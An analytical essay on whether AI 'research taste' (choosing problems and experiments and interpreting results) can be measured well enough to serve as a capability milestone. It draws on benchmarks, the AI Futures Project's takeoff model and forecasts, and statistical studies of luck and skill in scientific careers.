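# Can research taste be measured well enough to serve as an AI capability milestone?

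## What research taste is and what it takes to measure a skill

Research taste is skill at choosing problems and experiments and at drawing the right conclusions from results. AI researchers have long used the phrase about one another. Forecasters now apply it to AI systems too, because an AI that chose experiments as well as the best human researchers could take over much of the work of improving AI. Some forecasters treat taste as a quantity with levels that an AI can reach and pass, which works only if taste can be measured.

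Suppose a team at an AI company has ten ideas for improving its next language model, such as filtering the training text more strictly, changing how the learning rate falls during training, or mixing in more computer code. Each idea has a sensible argument behind it and needs a training run to test. Coding agents wrote the code for all ten overnight, but the team has computing time for only one run this week, so a bad choice would waste the week.

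### The parts of the skill

The team's decision is a case of experiment selection, which means choosing which experiment to run next within a given problem. Problem selection is the bigger choice somebody had already made, to work on better training rather than, say, on making the model cheaper to run. Once the run finishes, the team has to interpret it and decide whether a small gain is real or just the normal noise between any two training runs. Writing, running and debugging the code is implementation, a separate skill from taste.

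People define research taste differently, so two studies of "taste" can measure different things. In *Research Taste Exercises*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah (2021) used the word narrowly, to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compares AI systems with human experts, includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results in taste, but its benchmark covers only the last two. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) splits AI research into "experiment implementation" and "experiment selection", and its definition of selection includes generating ideas, ranking them and interpreting results.

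Jaffe and Sherburn published an example task, not included in the benchmark, that shows what a fixed problem looks like. The researcher gets a pool of about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million of them to train a small model. The architecture and training script are fixed, and the score is the model's prediction error averaged over the nine languages, each counting equally. The researcher has many decisions to make, such as how strictly to filter spam and how often to repeat the Zulu pages, given that the pool has 1.21 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu. But the researcher never has to decide whether multilingual data selection is worth the effort.

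Interpretation is easy to overlook in a list like this, but it can determine whether a project succeeds. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. A researcher who skips this step may choose good experiments and still base the next month's work on a chance result.

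The parts also differ in how quickly we can get evidence of a person's skill at them. Olah says taste is hard to develop because truly testing a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. A TasteVal run ends after at most 120 hours, and scoring a submission typically takes under ten minutes. Experiment selection is therefore far easier to study than problem selection, which is a large part of why benchmarks have concentrated on it, but that doesn't make it more important.

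In interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen found that high-level planning takes relatively little dedicated time but is crucial to whether a project is productive. OpenAI has since sorted its researchers' use of coding agents into six phases of work, following a taxonomy by the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Taste lies mostly in deciding, designing and analyzing, while building and running are implementation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what the agents write. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people keep the big decisions to themselves, but the fraction would be small either way because a plan is much shorter than a codebase.

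### Why choosing matters more when coding is cheap

An experiment in this field usually means training a model and checking whether a change helped. Training is expensive, and Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes researchers as constantly limited in how many experiments they can run. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's sketch of a typical month at a leading company, most of the computing power goes into one big training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small run a week, with tiny warm-up runs in between to catch bugs, and the ideas that survive move up to larger scales.

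If coding became a hundred times faster, the teams would still have to wait for their runs to finish, discuss the results, and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that AI software would improve only about five times faster in that situation, and their reasoning has held up reasonably well. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, guessed that overall research and development at Anthropic would double in speed only once its researchers were working about 3.5 times faster, because progress depends on compute as well as labor.

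The AI companies report the same shift in their own work. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the remaining question is "Which of these experiments is worth running?" At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although the company's compute supply had also grown. OpenAI expects compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

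If compute is the limit, better choices have the same effect as more compute. Jaffe and Sherburn base their definition on this idea, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score in half the computing time has twice the expert's experimental taste. There is a reasonable case that this overrates the skill. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also argues that even if AI never acquired good taste, it would still speed research up a lot by letting each person direct more work. If so, taste could matter little until the last stage of automation.

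### What a milestone asks of a measurement

A capability milestone is a defined level of AI ability that, when reached, should inform forecasts or trigger some action. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached one, an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that a person can direct through clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Meeting that definition requires very little taste, since a person supplies the task. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will presumably require more. AI companies' safety frameworks also list automated AI research as a capability to track, so a claim that a model has reached such a threshold may affect how the company handles it.

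To judge whether an AI has reached a capability milestone, an evaluator needs a score that measures the right skill precisely enough to show whether the AI is above or below the threshold. Psychologists and statisticians have long worked on this problem for human abilities, and four of their concepts come up repeatedly in measuring research taste.

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent measurements of the same thing agree. If one reviewer gives a proposal 8 out of 10 and an equally qualified reviewer gives it 3, the score depends more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

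Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts the later outcome it is meant to stand for. Review scores have it if proposals that got an 8 go on to achieve more than proposals that got a 5. Low reliability limits predictive validity. When reviewers' errors are random, the correlation between one reviewer's scores and any later outcome can't exceed the square root of the correlation between two reviewers' scores. So if two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.25, neither reviewer's scores can correlate with later impact at more than 0.5. High reliability doesn't guarantee predictive validity, because reviewers who follow the same fashion will agree with each other even when it misleads them.

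Construct validity is whether a test measures the skill it is named after. If the fastest programmer always wins a contest in choosing experiments, the contest is measuring programming. Jaffe and Sherburn deal with this by having one fixed AI agent write all the code, for human experts and models alike. AI benchmarks often have poor construct validity. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and concluded that very few offer rigorous evaluations. According to Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, about half of the papers in one literature review did not clearly define what they meant to measure.

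Range restriction weakens a correlation when we observe only the cases that scored well. For example, a funder that pays for only the top-scoring tenth of proposals never learns how the others would have done, and the scores may seem to predict almost nothing about how the winners do.

### A model of choosing one experiment from ten

In a simple model of the team with ten candidates, each candidate idea has a true payoff drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the average idea is worth 0 and about one in six is worth more than 1. The researcher can't see the payoffs but makes a forecast for each candidate. The correlation between forecasts and payoffs, ρ, is 0 if the researcher is guessing and 1 if the forecasts are perfect.

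With the forecasts on the same standard scale, each payoff equals ρ times the forecast plus noise that averages zero. The researcher runs the candidate with the highest forecast. The highest of ten standard normal draws averages about 1.54, so the expected payoff is about 1.54ρ. For n candidates, the expected payoff is ρ times the expected maximum of n draws.

Many tests of taste show a judge two options and count how often the judge picks the better one. In the model, the judge is right whenever the option with the higher forecast also has the higher payoff. For normal variables, this happens with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The last column of the table expresses taste in terms of compute, as the number of experiments that a team picking at random would have to run, keeping only the best result, to do as well as one chosen run.

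| ρ | Pairwise accuracy | Expected payoff, best-looking of ten | Random runs needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.46 | just under 2 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.92 | between 3 and 4 |
| 0.75 | 77% | 1.15 | about 5 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.54 | 10 |

Pairwise accuracy makes differences in taste look smaller than they are. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (2026), found that the best AI model picked the research proposal that experts preferred in 60% of pairs, against an estimated 77% for an experienced researcher. If those were accuracies about payoffs, they would correspond to a ρ of about 0.31 and 0.75, and the researcher's picks would be worth 2.4 times the model's. (They are accuracies about experts' preferences, so the conversion is only an illustration.)

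Having more ideas is a weak substitute for judging them well. A researcher with ρ = 0.3 who considers a hundred candidates instead of ten raises the expected payoff from 0.46 to 0.75. That researcher would need more than 500 candidates to match what a researcher with ρ = 0.6 gets from ten.

In this model, skill also takes many choices to detect. If one researcher with ρ = 0.6 and another with ρ = 0.3 each choose from their own set of ten ideas, the weaker forecaster will get the better result a little over a third of the time. Each of them has to make about 22 choices before the stronger one has a 95% chance of being ahead on average. That takes five months at one training run a week, but most of a decade at Olah's few pieces of feedback a year. Range restriction makes skill even harder to measure from past records. If only the top tenth of ideas by forecast are ever tested, a true correlation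 of 0.6 shrinks to about 0.3 among the experiments with known results.

The model assumes that forecasts and payoffs are jointly normal, that the candidates are independent of one another, and that a payoff is a single number that doesn't depend on who runs the experiment. Real research fits these assumptions only loosely. The list of candidates is also given, so the model leaves out the skill of thinking up a better list. I worry most about the assumption of normality. If a few ideas are worth more than all the rest together, spotting those few matters most, and a forecaster's correlation over ordinary ideas may poorly predict whether they can. Treating a payoff as a single number is a fair approximation within a fixed problem, where everyone is trying to improve the same score, but different problems often have no common unit.

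There are three competing views on how to treat research taste. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats it as a quantity that can be used in forecasts. In the model, taste grows as AI improves and eventually reaches the level of the top human researcher, a milestone the project calls the superhuman AI researcher. Skeptics argue that a record of good choices can't separate the skill of the person or system that made them from luck and circumstance. Others would not measure taste at all and would base milestones on research speed, meaning how much faster AI progress goes with AI's help than without it.

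## The view that taste is a quantity forecasts can use

The AI Futures Project quantifies research taste because it needs a number for its forecasts. Any forecast of what happens after AI has taken over coding depends on assumptions about who chooses the experiments and how well.

Its first attempt came in April 2025, when Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. (They later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later.)

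### The milestones in AI 2027

The takeoff forecast that accompanied the scenario treats coding and taste as separate milestones. A superhuman coder does the coding work of AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer, and 5% of the company's compute is enough to run 30 copies for each of its researchers. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same requirements for the whole research job, including choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to reach the coding milestone first, because examples of code are plentiful and programs can be checked with tests. It is much harder to check whether a piece of research contributed anything to its field.

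Each milestone has a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the superhuman coder a multiplier of 5, the speedup they expected from very fast coding, and the superhuman AI researcher a multiplier of 25. They guessed how long human researchers would need to get from the first milestone to the second without AI help. They gave a 15% chance that it would take no time, since the first superhuman coder might already have the necessary taste, and otherwise their median was four years. With AI help, as the multiplier rises from 5 towards 25, the gap shrinks to a median of 0.3 years, or under four months.

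Those four years depended on what the superhuman coder would lack. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought it would most likely lack suitable training. An AI could practise by predicting an experiment's result before it runs, for example, or by guessing the most promising breakthroughs in the months after its training data ends. But they conceded that getting correct answers to train against seemed really hard, and they gave a 30% chance that the gap would be a scientific problem rather than an engineering one.

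They also forecast taste beyond the best human's because, they wrote, research without better experiment selection would "hit sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks". *TastyBench*, a later benchmark, quotes this passage.

### How the AI Futures Model works

In an AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Eli Lifland explained a mistake in the timelines forecast published with *AI 2027*. The forecast assumed that if AI doubled the productivity of software research, progress would stay twice as fast forever. But each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas, so the speedup would shrink. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 corrects this and represents taste directly, rather than including it in a guess about the productivity multiplier.

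The new model has three stages. The first ends with the automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with the superhuman AI researcher. If a company had this AI today, its research taste would match that of a staff whose researchers were all as good as the best one, and running it would take 1% of the company's compute. The AI Futures Project dropped the old requirement of 30 times the speed and 30 times as many copies, so the milestone now depends much more directly on taste. In the third stage, AI improves itself. One marker in this stage is the superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the gap between the best and the median.

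Underneath the stages is a loop of four quantities. Experiment throughput, X, is roughly how much experimentation the company gets through. It combines coding labor L and experiment compute C:

X = [a·C^r + (1 − a)·L^r]^(1/r), with r about −0.155

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. The formula first adjusts both inputs for diminishing returns, so a hundred times the coding labor counts as ten times as much, and ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times as much. Because r is negative, throughput levels off if coding labor grows without limit while compute stays fixed. Lifland recalled on AXRP that infinite coding labor would speed research up by something like 15 times. The project's 90% interval for that limit runs from 2 to about 200.

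Research effort, R, is throughput multiplied by taste, T:

R = T × X

A company whose taste doubles gets twice the research out of the same experiments. Taste has limits in the model too, but they are much further away, so Lifland expects any very fast takeoff to come mostly from taste. An earlier model by Tom Davidson and Houlden converted every software gain into an equivalent number of extra workers, which the AI Futures Project considers a much less natural unit than the quality of taste.

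Research effort then raises software efficiency, S, which measures how much capability the company gets from a given amount of training compute:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, constant effort would produce steady exponential growth. At the model's median value of 0.315, each doubling of efficiency takes about 24% longer than the last if effort stays constant.

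Multiplying S by training compute gives effective compute, E, the model's general measure of AI capability. More effective compute produces AI with better taste, which raises research effort, completing the feedback loop.

A forecast can omit the taste term. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the same law for software efficiency, but its inputs are labor, compute and the fraction of tasks that AI has automated. In that model, choosing experiments is one more kind of work to automate. The AI Futures Project wants to know what happens after automation, when AI can be better at choosing experiments than any person, and a fraction that stops at 100% can't represent that.

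### The scale for human and AI taste

The model assumes that human taste follows a lognormal distribution, so the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve. The median researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1 by definition. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher on the log scale, has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.53.

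| Position | Standard deviations from the median | Taste |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | −0.67 | 0.75 |
| Median | 0 | 1 |
| 90th percentile | 1.28 | 1.7 |
| 99th percentile | 2.33 | 2.7 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 9.3 | about 51 |

Someone at the 90th percentile of research taste gets more than twice as much out of the same experiment budget as someone at the 25th. That is a big difference between colleagues, but much smaller than the hundredfold gap people often imagine between a few geniuses and ordinary researchers.

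AI systems go on the same scale. The model assumes that an AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations each time its effective compute grows by a given factor. Since each standard deviation multiplies taste by 1.53, taste is a power of effective compute:

T ∝ E^m

At the model's median value for m, 0.248, doubling effective compute raises an AI's taste by about 19%. Raising its taste from the level of the median researcher to the 99.9th percentile would take roughly 200 times as much effective compute.

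### When better taste speeds up its own improvement

In the project's hypothetical scenario, the supply of compute stops growing, coding stops improving, and only AI's taste gets better. A taste-only singularity would occur if each doubling of research speed then took less time than the one before.

Each doubling of software efficiency multiplies taste, and so research effort, by 2^m. The next doubling requires 2^β times as much total effort, so progress accelerates if m is greater than β. At the median values, a doubling of efficiency increases research effort by 19%, but the next doubling requires 24% more total effort, so it takes about 5% longer. Taste doubles after about four doublings of efficiency, and the delays compound, so each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before, or about 20% longer.

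*AI 2027* had assumed that each doubling would take only about 0.7 times as long as the last. The new median is much more conservative, but the uncertainty is wide. Doublings got faster in 38% of the December simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as *AI 2027* had assumed. Takeoff can also be fast without a taste-only singularity, because in practice compute keeps growing. The median simulation went from automated coder to superintelligence in five years.

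The threshold therefore falls in the middle of the plausible range, and modest changes to the taste parameters can move a forecast across it. This is the strongest reason to measure taste well.

### Where the numbers come from

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameters have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses. Writing the guesses down lets critics replace them with their own and see what changes.

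Lifland told AXRP that the estimate of how much human taste varies comes mostly from surveys. For *AI 2027*, the forecasters asked AI researchers how much taste differed between the best and the median researcher at their company, and how much progress would slow with a tenth of the experiment compute. One survey with 12 respondents also provided a check on the distribution's shape. If taste is lognormal, it should rise by the same factor per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top, so the ratio of the two should be 1. The median ratio was 1.01 if "the top" meant the best of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if it meant the best of 100.

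Lifland said to take this "with a huge grain of salt". The answers fit the assumed curve, but they are opinions about colleagues. A researcher makes few big choices, and their results take a long time to appear, so even people who work closely together have little evidence that one is 3.7 times as good as another. The respondents may also share an idea of a great researcher, in which case their agreement is weak evidence.

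The rate at which AI's taste improves is even harder to estimate. The forecasters looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures and assumed taste would improve similarly. However, the skills with a good historical record are the ones that were easy to score, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had themselves argued that easily scored skills are easier to automate. If so, the comparison would overestimate how quickly taste improves. Lifland told AXRP that the rate essentially hadn't "been studied at all, publicly at least", and called it the most important parameter for judging whether a fast intelligence explosion comes from taste.

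The forecasters estimate β by running the model over the history of AI since the early or mid 2010s and choosing a value that fits. β therefore has a firmer basis than the taste parameters, but the estimate still depends on the model having the right form. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in December that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about particular parameters.

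### Averaging a lab and going beyond the human range

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, spent about an hour with the model's makers and then published a list of doubts. One was about how the model turns individual taste into company taste. In the model, AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average over everyone, human or AI, still making choices. With the spread in the table, an AI as good as the median researcher would raise that average by only about 12%, while one at the 99.9th percentile would multiply it by 3.4.

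Kwa thought averaging probably underweights the best researchers, because they set the direction for everybody else. In a lab of a thousand people, the three best researchers together account for about 1% of the total when taste is averaged. That might be reasonable if everyone chose their own experiments and had an equal share of compute. But if those three decide which problems the lab works on, a mistake by one of them could waste the work of hundreds. The model uses the same number for setting a research direction and for picking next week's run, so a lab with one excellent director scores the same as a lab with one excellent junior researcher.

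Lifland replied that the simplest fix was to replace the average with some other rule, which the team had meant to do but ran out of time for. A more faithful version would need a compute budget for each person and each AI, which he expected to be complicated. He also said the model doesn't really cover cases where human and AI taste complement each other. If the people at the top count for more, then replacing the weaker researchers matters less than the model implies, and the big jump comes only when AI can outperform the directors.

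Kwa also questioned the top of the scale. The superintelligent AI researcher sits 9.3 standard deviations above the median, whereas the best of ten billion people would be at about 6.4. Kwa had "no idea" whether someone that far out could find research ideas 50 times better. Lifland answered that the full model includes limits on taste, so growth is slower than exponential in practice, and that the exponential is a good approximation around the human range. This is a fair defense of using the exponential for the superhuman AI researcher, which only has to match the best human. It is a weaker defense of the forecasts beyond that milestone, because surveys of human researchers can't measure how steep the curve is above the human range.

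The gain from choosing well is also limited. In the earlier model of a team choosing one idea from ten, going from a ρ of 0.3 to perfect foresight raises the expected payoff by a factor of only 3.3. A fifty-fold improvement has to come from something else, such as thinking up much better ideas or spotting a rare, enormously valuable one. Both count as research taste, but a test in which an AI chooses among ordinary options would measure neither.

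Kwa suggested that coding and taste might be two ends of one continuum, from small tasks to large ones. In that case the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher might not be separate steps. Another participant in the discussion objected to treating taste as a general capacity. In their view, taste is a set of rules of thumb that people learn from experiments, and it loses value as the field changes. An AI's taste would then depend on how many recent experiments it had learned from, as well as on its effective compute.

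Kwa's own conclusion was that someone really needed to do experiments on research taste, and that this had become possible.

### How the forecasts changed in 2026

The forecasters shortened their timelines in the spring, mainly because of evidence other than taste measurements. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecasts began to use a taste measurement in August, when P-Zero Research, the organization behind TasteVal, shared early results. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the forecasters' parameters for the ratio between the best and the median researcher and for the rate at which AI's taste improves.

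| Forecaster | Best researcher relative to median | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Lifland, after | 4 | 2.3 |
| Halstead | 4.35 | 2.69 |
| Kokotajlo | 4 | 3 |

The results also influenced Halstead's numbers, but Kokotajlo left his unchanged because his rate was already the highest. Seemingly small differences among the three forecasters put their values on both sides of the threshold for a taste-only singularity. If everything else stays at the December medians, Lifland's new values make each doubling of taste take about 7% longer than the one before, while Halstead's make it about 8% shorter and Kokotajlo's about 11% shorter. These are not their actual forecasts, because each forecaster also has a separate estimate of β. Still, three people who work together and have seen the same evidence can disagree about whether taste alone would make progress accelerate.

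The timing of the early results was also a surprise. In December, Kokotajlo found that his settings implied AI would match the taste of a median AI company researcher around May 2030, which sounded about right to him. By August 2026, Halstead had reported that the AI model Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on P-Zero's tasks. He took this as a sign that human-level coding was nearer too. AI's taste may have reached this level years earlier than forecast, or the forecast and the result may concern different skills. P-Zero's tasks have results that can be checked, while taste in the forecasting model includes setting a company's research direction. The forecasting model can't be used to distinguish between these explanations because it treats taste as a single quantity.

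The forecasts moved much further in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at 50%. They now describe the milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

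Lifland and colleagues brought the expected date of the taste milestone forward to the following year because of an estimate of research speed. METR had judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The early taste results in August had led them to adjust only a few parameters.

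## The view that taste cannot be separated from luck and circumstance

Forecasters can put research taste into an equation only if it is a trait of the person or AI making the choices, and skeptics doubt that it is. A researcher with a string of successes may have been lucky, may have worked somewhere full of good ideas, or may have habits that suit one field for a few years. Skeptics can accept that some choices are better than others, but they deny that the evidence we can collect shows who makes the good ones or whether the same people will keep making them. They make four arguments, which have different weaknesses.

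### A record of hits may be luck

Most papers get few citations and a handful get thousands. If a few results account for most of the impact of research, and each researcher makes only a few big choices, some researchers will have outstanding records by chance, and we will notice them and credit them with taste.

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tested how much chance can explain. They studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale forced him to retire. Physicists tend to publish their most-cited paper in their first 20 years,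 but this pattern stayed the same when Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's papers, so changes in how much people publish are enough to explain it.

The random timing favors luck, but a model of pure luck failed. If every paper drew its impact from the same distribution, whoever wrote it, the scientists with the biggest hits would mostly be those who published most. In the data, physicists whose other papers were well cited also had bigger hits. Sinatra and colleagues therefore gave each scientist a constant factor, Q:

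impact = Q × p

Here p is drawn at random for each paper from a distribution that all scientists share. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log Q + log p, and both terms roughly follow bell curves. The variance is 0.21 for log Q and 0.93 for log p. Luck therefore accounts for 82% of the variation between papers, and differences between people account for the other 18%.

That 18% is still a lot. One standard deviation multiplies Q by 1.58, and a physicist at the 99.9th percentile has about 4.1 times the median Q. The AI Futures Project's figures for taste, 1.53 and 3.7, are surprisingly similar, but Q includes everything that makes a scientist's papers well cited, not only taste.

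To see how long a record has to be, take two physicists who each publish N papers. The gap between their average log impacts has a variance of 2 × 0.93/N. The one with the higher Q has a 95% chance of being ahead when the true gap is 1.645 times the standard deviation, which gives

N = 2 × 0.93 × 1.645² / (log of the ratio of their Qs)²

| Ratio of the two Qs | Chance that the stronger scientist's paper wins, one paper each | Papers each for a 95% chance of being ahead |
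|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 56% | about 100 |
| 1.58 (one standard deviation) | 63% | 24 |
| 2 | 69% | 11 |
| 6.7 | 92% | 2 |

The last row compares two real physicists from the study, with Qs of 9.99 and 1.49, who could be told apart from almost any publication record. For two people one standard deviation apart, the 24 papers needed could take a decade to write, and the citations take another ten years to come in. Sinatra and colleagues put the error in Q below 10% after 20 papers, but their own variances seem to imply a standard error of about 22%.

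The answer also depends heavily on the data. In *Success and luck in creative careers*, Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019) fitted the same model to films, music, books and 14 fields of science. They treated Q as the true score on a test and p as the error, so luck's share of the variance measures unreliability. In theoretical computer science that share was only 52%. At that level, six papers each would be enough to separate two people one standard deviation apart. Neither study covers the unpublished experiments of an AI company. The physicists had also all lasted 20 years in the profession, which probably makes Q look less variable than it is among everyone who starts.

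Even a precise estimate of Q would not isolate taste. Sinatra and colleagues interpret p as the potential of the project a scientist happens to pick and Q as what the scientist makes of it, which would make problem selection entirely luck. Citations can't support this interpretation, because a scientist who always picks projects twice as promising would have the same record as one who picks at random and gets twice as much out of each. Either advantage would raise Q, as would a good university or a famous supervisor. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much Q depends on such factors.

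Q might even be mostly reputation. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists who each published 25 papers. Citations spread by copying, and authors who already had many citations were more likely to have theirs copied. In over half of the simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If citations did not depend on the author, the chance of that would be 0.2%. The simulated careers looked much like the real ones, with apparent differences in Q that came from early luck. Simkin adds that Sinatra and colleagues miscalculated one prediction of the pure-luck model, and that the corrected version fits much better, though still worse than the Q model.

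The simulation shows that reputation could produce a stable Q, but not that it does. Simkin's check on prizes suggests that citations partly reflect merit. Of 22 winners of the Abel Prize in mathematics, 6 are among the 100,000 most-cited scientists. Fewer than 1% of all mathematicians are on that list, so winners are almost 30 times as likely to be on it. Most winners are still missing from it, including Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Simkin's *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) suggested that a high Q reflects marketing ability more than good work. *The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel or Abel Prize* (2021) uses a more plausible model, which splits Q into true talent and an unrelated factor.

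The luck argument is a strong reason not to judge anyone on three or four big choices, but it is weak evidence that researchers have no lasting differences in taste. A benchmark can reduce the effect of luck by having each researcher make many choices, but only where results arrive quickly.

### Nobody sees what the rejected projects would have produced

A good choice is one that beats the alternatives, and in most research nobody pursues the alternatives. If a lab picks one project out of ten and it succeeds, we learn that the project was good, but not whether any of the other nine would have been better.

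Circumstance is a different problem from luck, and a longer record doesn't solve it. In the earlier model of choosing one idea from ten, a researcher whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with the payoffs can expect a payoff of 0.92 when the ideas average 0. A colleague with no taste, who picks at random in a lab where the ideas average 1, can expect a payoff of 1. After a thousand projects the colleague will have the better record, and an outsider could discover the colleague's lack of taste only by finding out what the rejected ideas were worth.

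Funders of research have the same difficulty. Buck and Marcum (2025) want public agencies to disclose unfunded grant applications, or at least their abstracts and review scores, so that other researchers can judge how well the agencies choose. They also think disclosure might lead funders to support a wider range of research. Outsiders usually don't know which projects an agency has rejected. Disclosure would change that, but they still couldn't see what those projects would have achieved, unless someone else had funded them. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) could compare review scores with later results at the US National Institutes of Health only for grants that the agency had awarded.

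Tests of AI have the same gap. Anthropic took real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found moments where the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, then judged whether the AI or the human had the better idea. The record showed where the human's choice had led, but the judge had to estimate where the AI's would have led, because nobody had tried it.

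When the outcomes of research proposals are unknown, evaluators often use expert opinion instead. Anthropic says of TASTE, the benchmark of safety proposals, that for the tasks hardest to verify "we have to use human judgment as ground truth." This gives every option a label, including the ones nobody carried out, but the labels are still forecasts. A model that agreed with all of them would show that it shares the experts' taste, which is also in doubt.

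The argument is much weaker for experiment selection. If ten small training runs cost little, an evaluator can do all ten and compare a researcher's pick with the nine rejected options. Cost is mostly what stops evaluators from doing this more widely. The obstacle is harder to remove for problem selection, because the alternative to a research program may be another program that would take twenty people three years, and its value would depend on what everyone else did in the meantime. Some designs recover part of the missing information, but none can do so cheaply at that scale.

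### Taste is local and goes stale

The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut raises a different objection, which would apply even if we could see every outcome. Sourbut describes research as exploration (trying things to find out what happens) and taste as a learned feel for the value of information. An experiment has a high value of information if its result is likely to improve later decisions. A training run whose outcome everyone can predict has almost none, even if it goes perfectly.

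The earlier objection to the AI Futures Model, that taste loses value as a field changes, follows from this account. Taste is most reliable on problems similar to the ones people learned it from, so Sourbut treats it as a kind of capital that depreciates slowly in a stable field and quickly in a fast-changing one like AI.

A simple equation shows why this matters for forecasts. Suppose a research group runs x experiments a year, gains g units of taste from each, and loses a fraction δ of its stock of taste K every year:

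dK/dt = gx − δK

The stock settles at gx/δ. If AI lets the group run twice as many experiments, its taste eventually doubles. If the field then moves twice as fast, δ doubles and taste falls back to where it started. Sourbut doesn't give an equation, and the real relationship is surely messier. The AI Futures Model doesn't include this loss, so better taste in that model speeds up research without making anyone's intuitions obsolete.

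Sourbut doesn't conclude that AI will have poor taste. Copies of an AI can directly share what they observe, and together they could learn from far more experiments than any human sees in a lifetime. That would mean a much larger x in the equation. A forecast would then depend more on how far taste carries over to new problems, and how much experience an AI needs to acquire it, than on how good its taste is today.

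There is little direct evidence on how fast taste goes out of date. In *Two rules for good research taste*, the machine-learning researcher agarriga recalls being drawn to methods with difficult mathematics, believing they would reveal truths few others could reach. As a result, agarriga spent years working on Bayesian machine learning and was depressed to realize that the belief was wrong. This shows taste changing with experience, though the original taste seems to have been bad from the start rather than to have gone out of date.

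Physicists' careers offer a larger but more ambiguous test. Sinatra and colleagues compared the first and second halves of 823 careers with at least 50 papers each. For 95% of these physicists, Q changed no more than chance would explain. Q should have risen if taste only accumulated, or fallen if it only went stale. The two effects may balance, but Q may equally have been stable because it measures reputation, or because the skills that matter for citations don't go out of date. Q may also be less constant than this result suggests. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang, Sinatra and colleagues, 2017) models careers in which impact is higher for a stretch, a pattern the Q model wasn't built to capture.

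If taste is local, a percentile of taste means little without a field and a date. *AI 2027* described one fictional AI as having the taste of a 25th-percentile scientist at its company. A reader on an online forum asked whether such categories make sense, and another critic checked studies cited beside the claim and concluded that they didn't support it. Percentiles are also hard to measure precisely. With the variances from physics, it would take about 53 papers from each scientist to tell one at the 25th percentile from one at the median.

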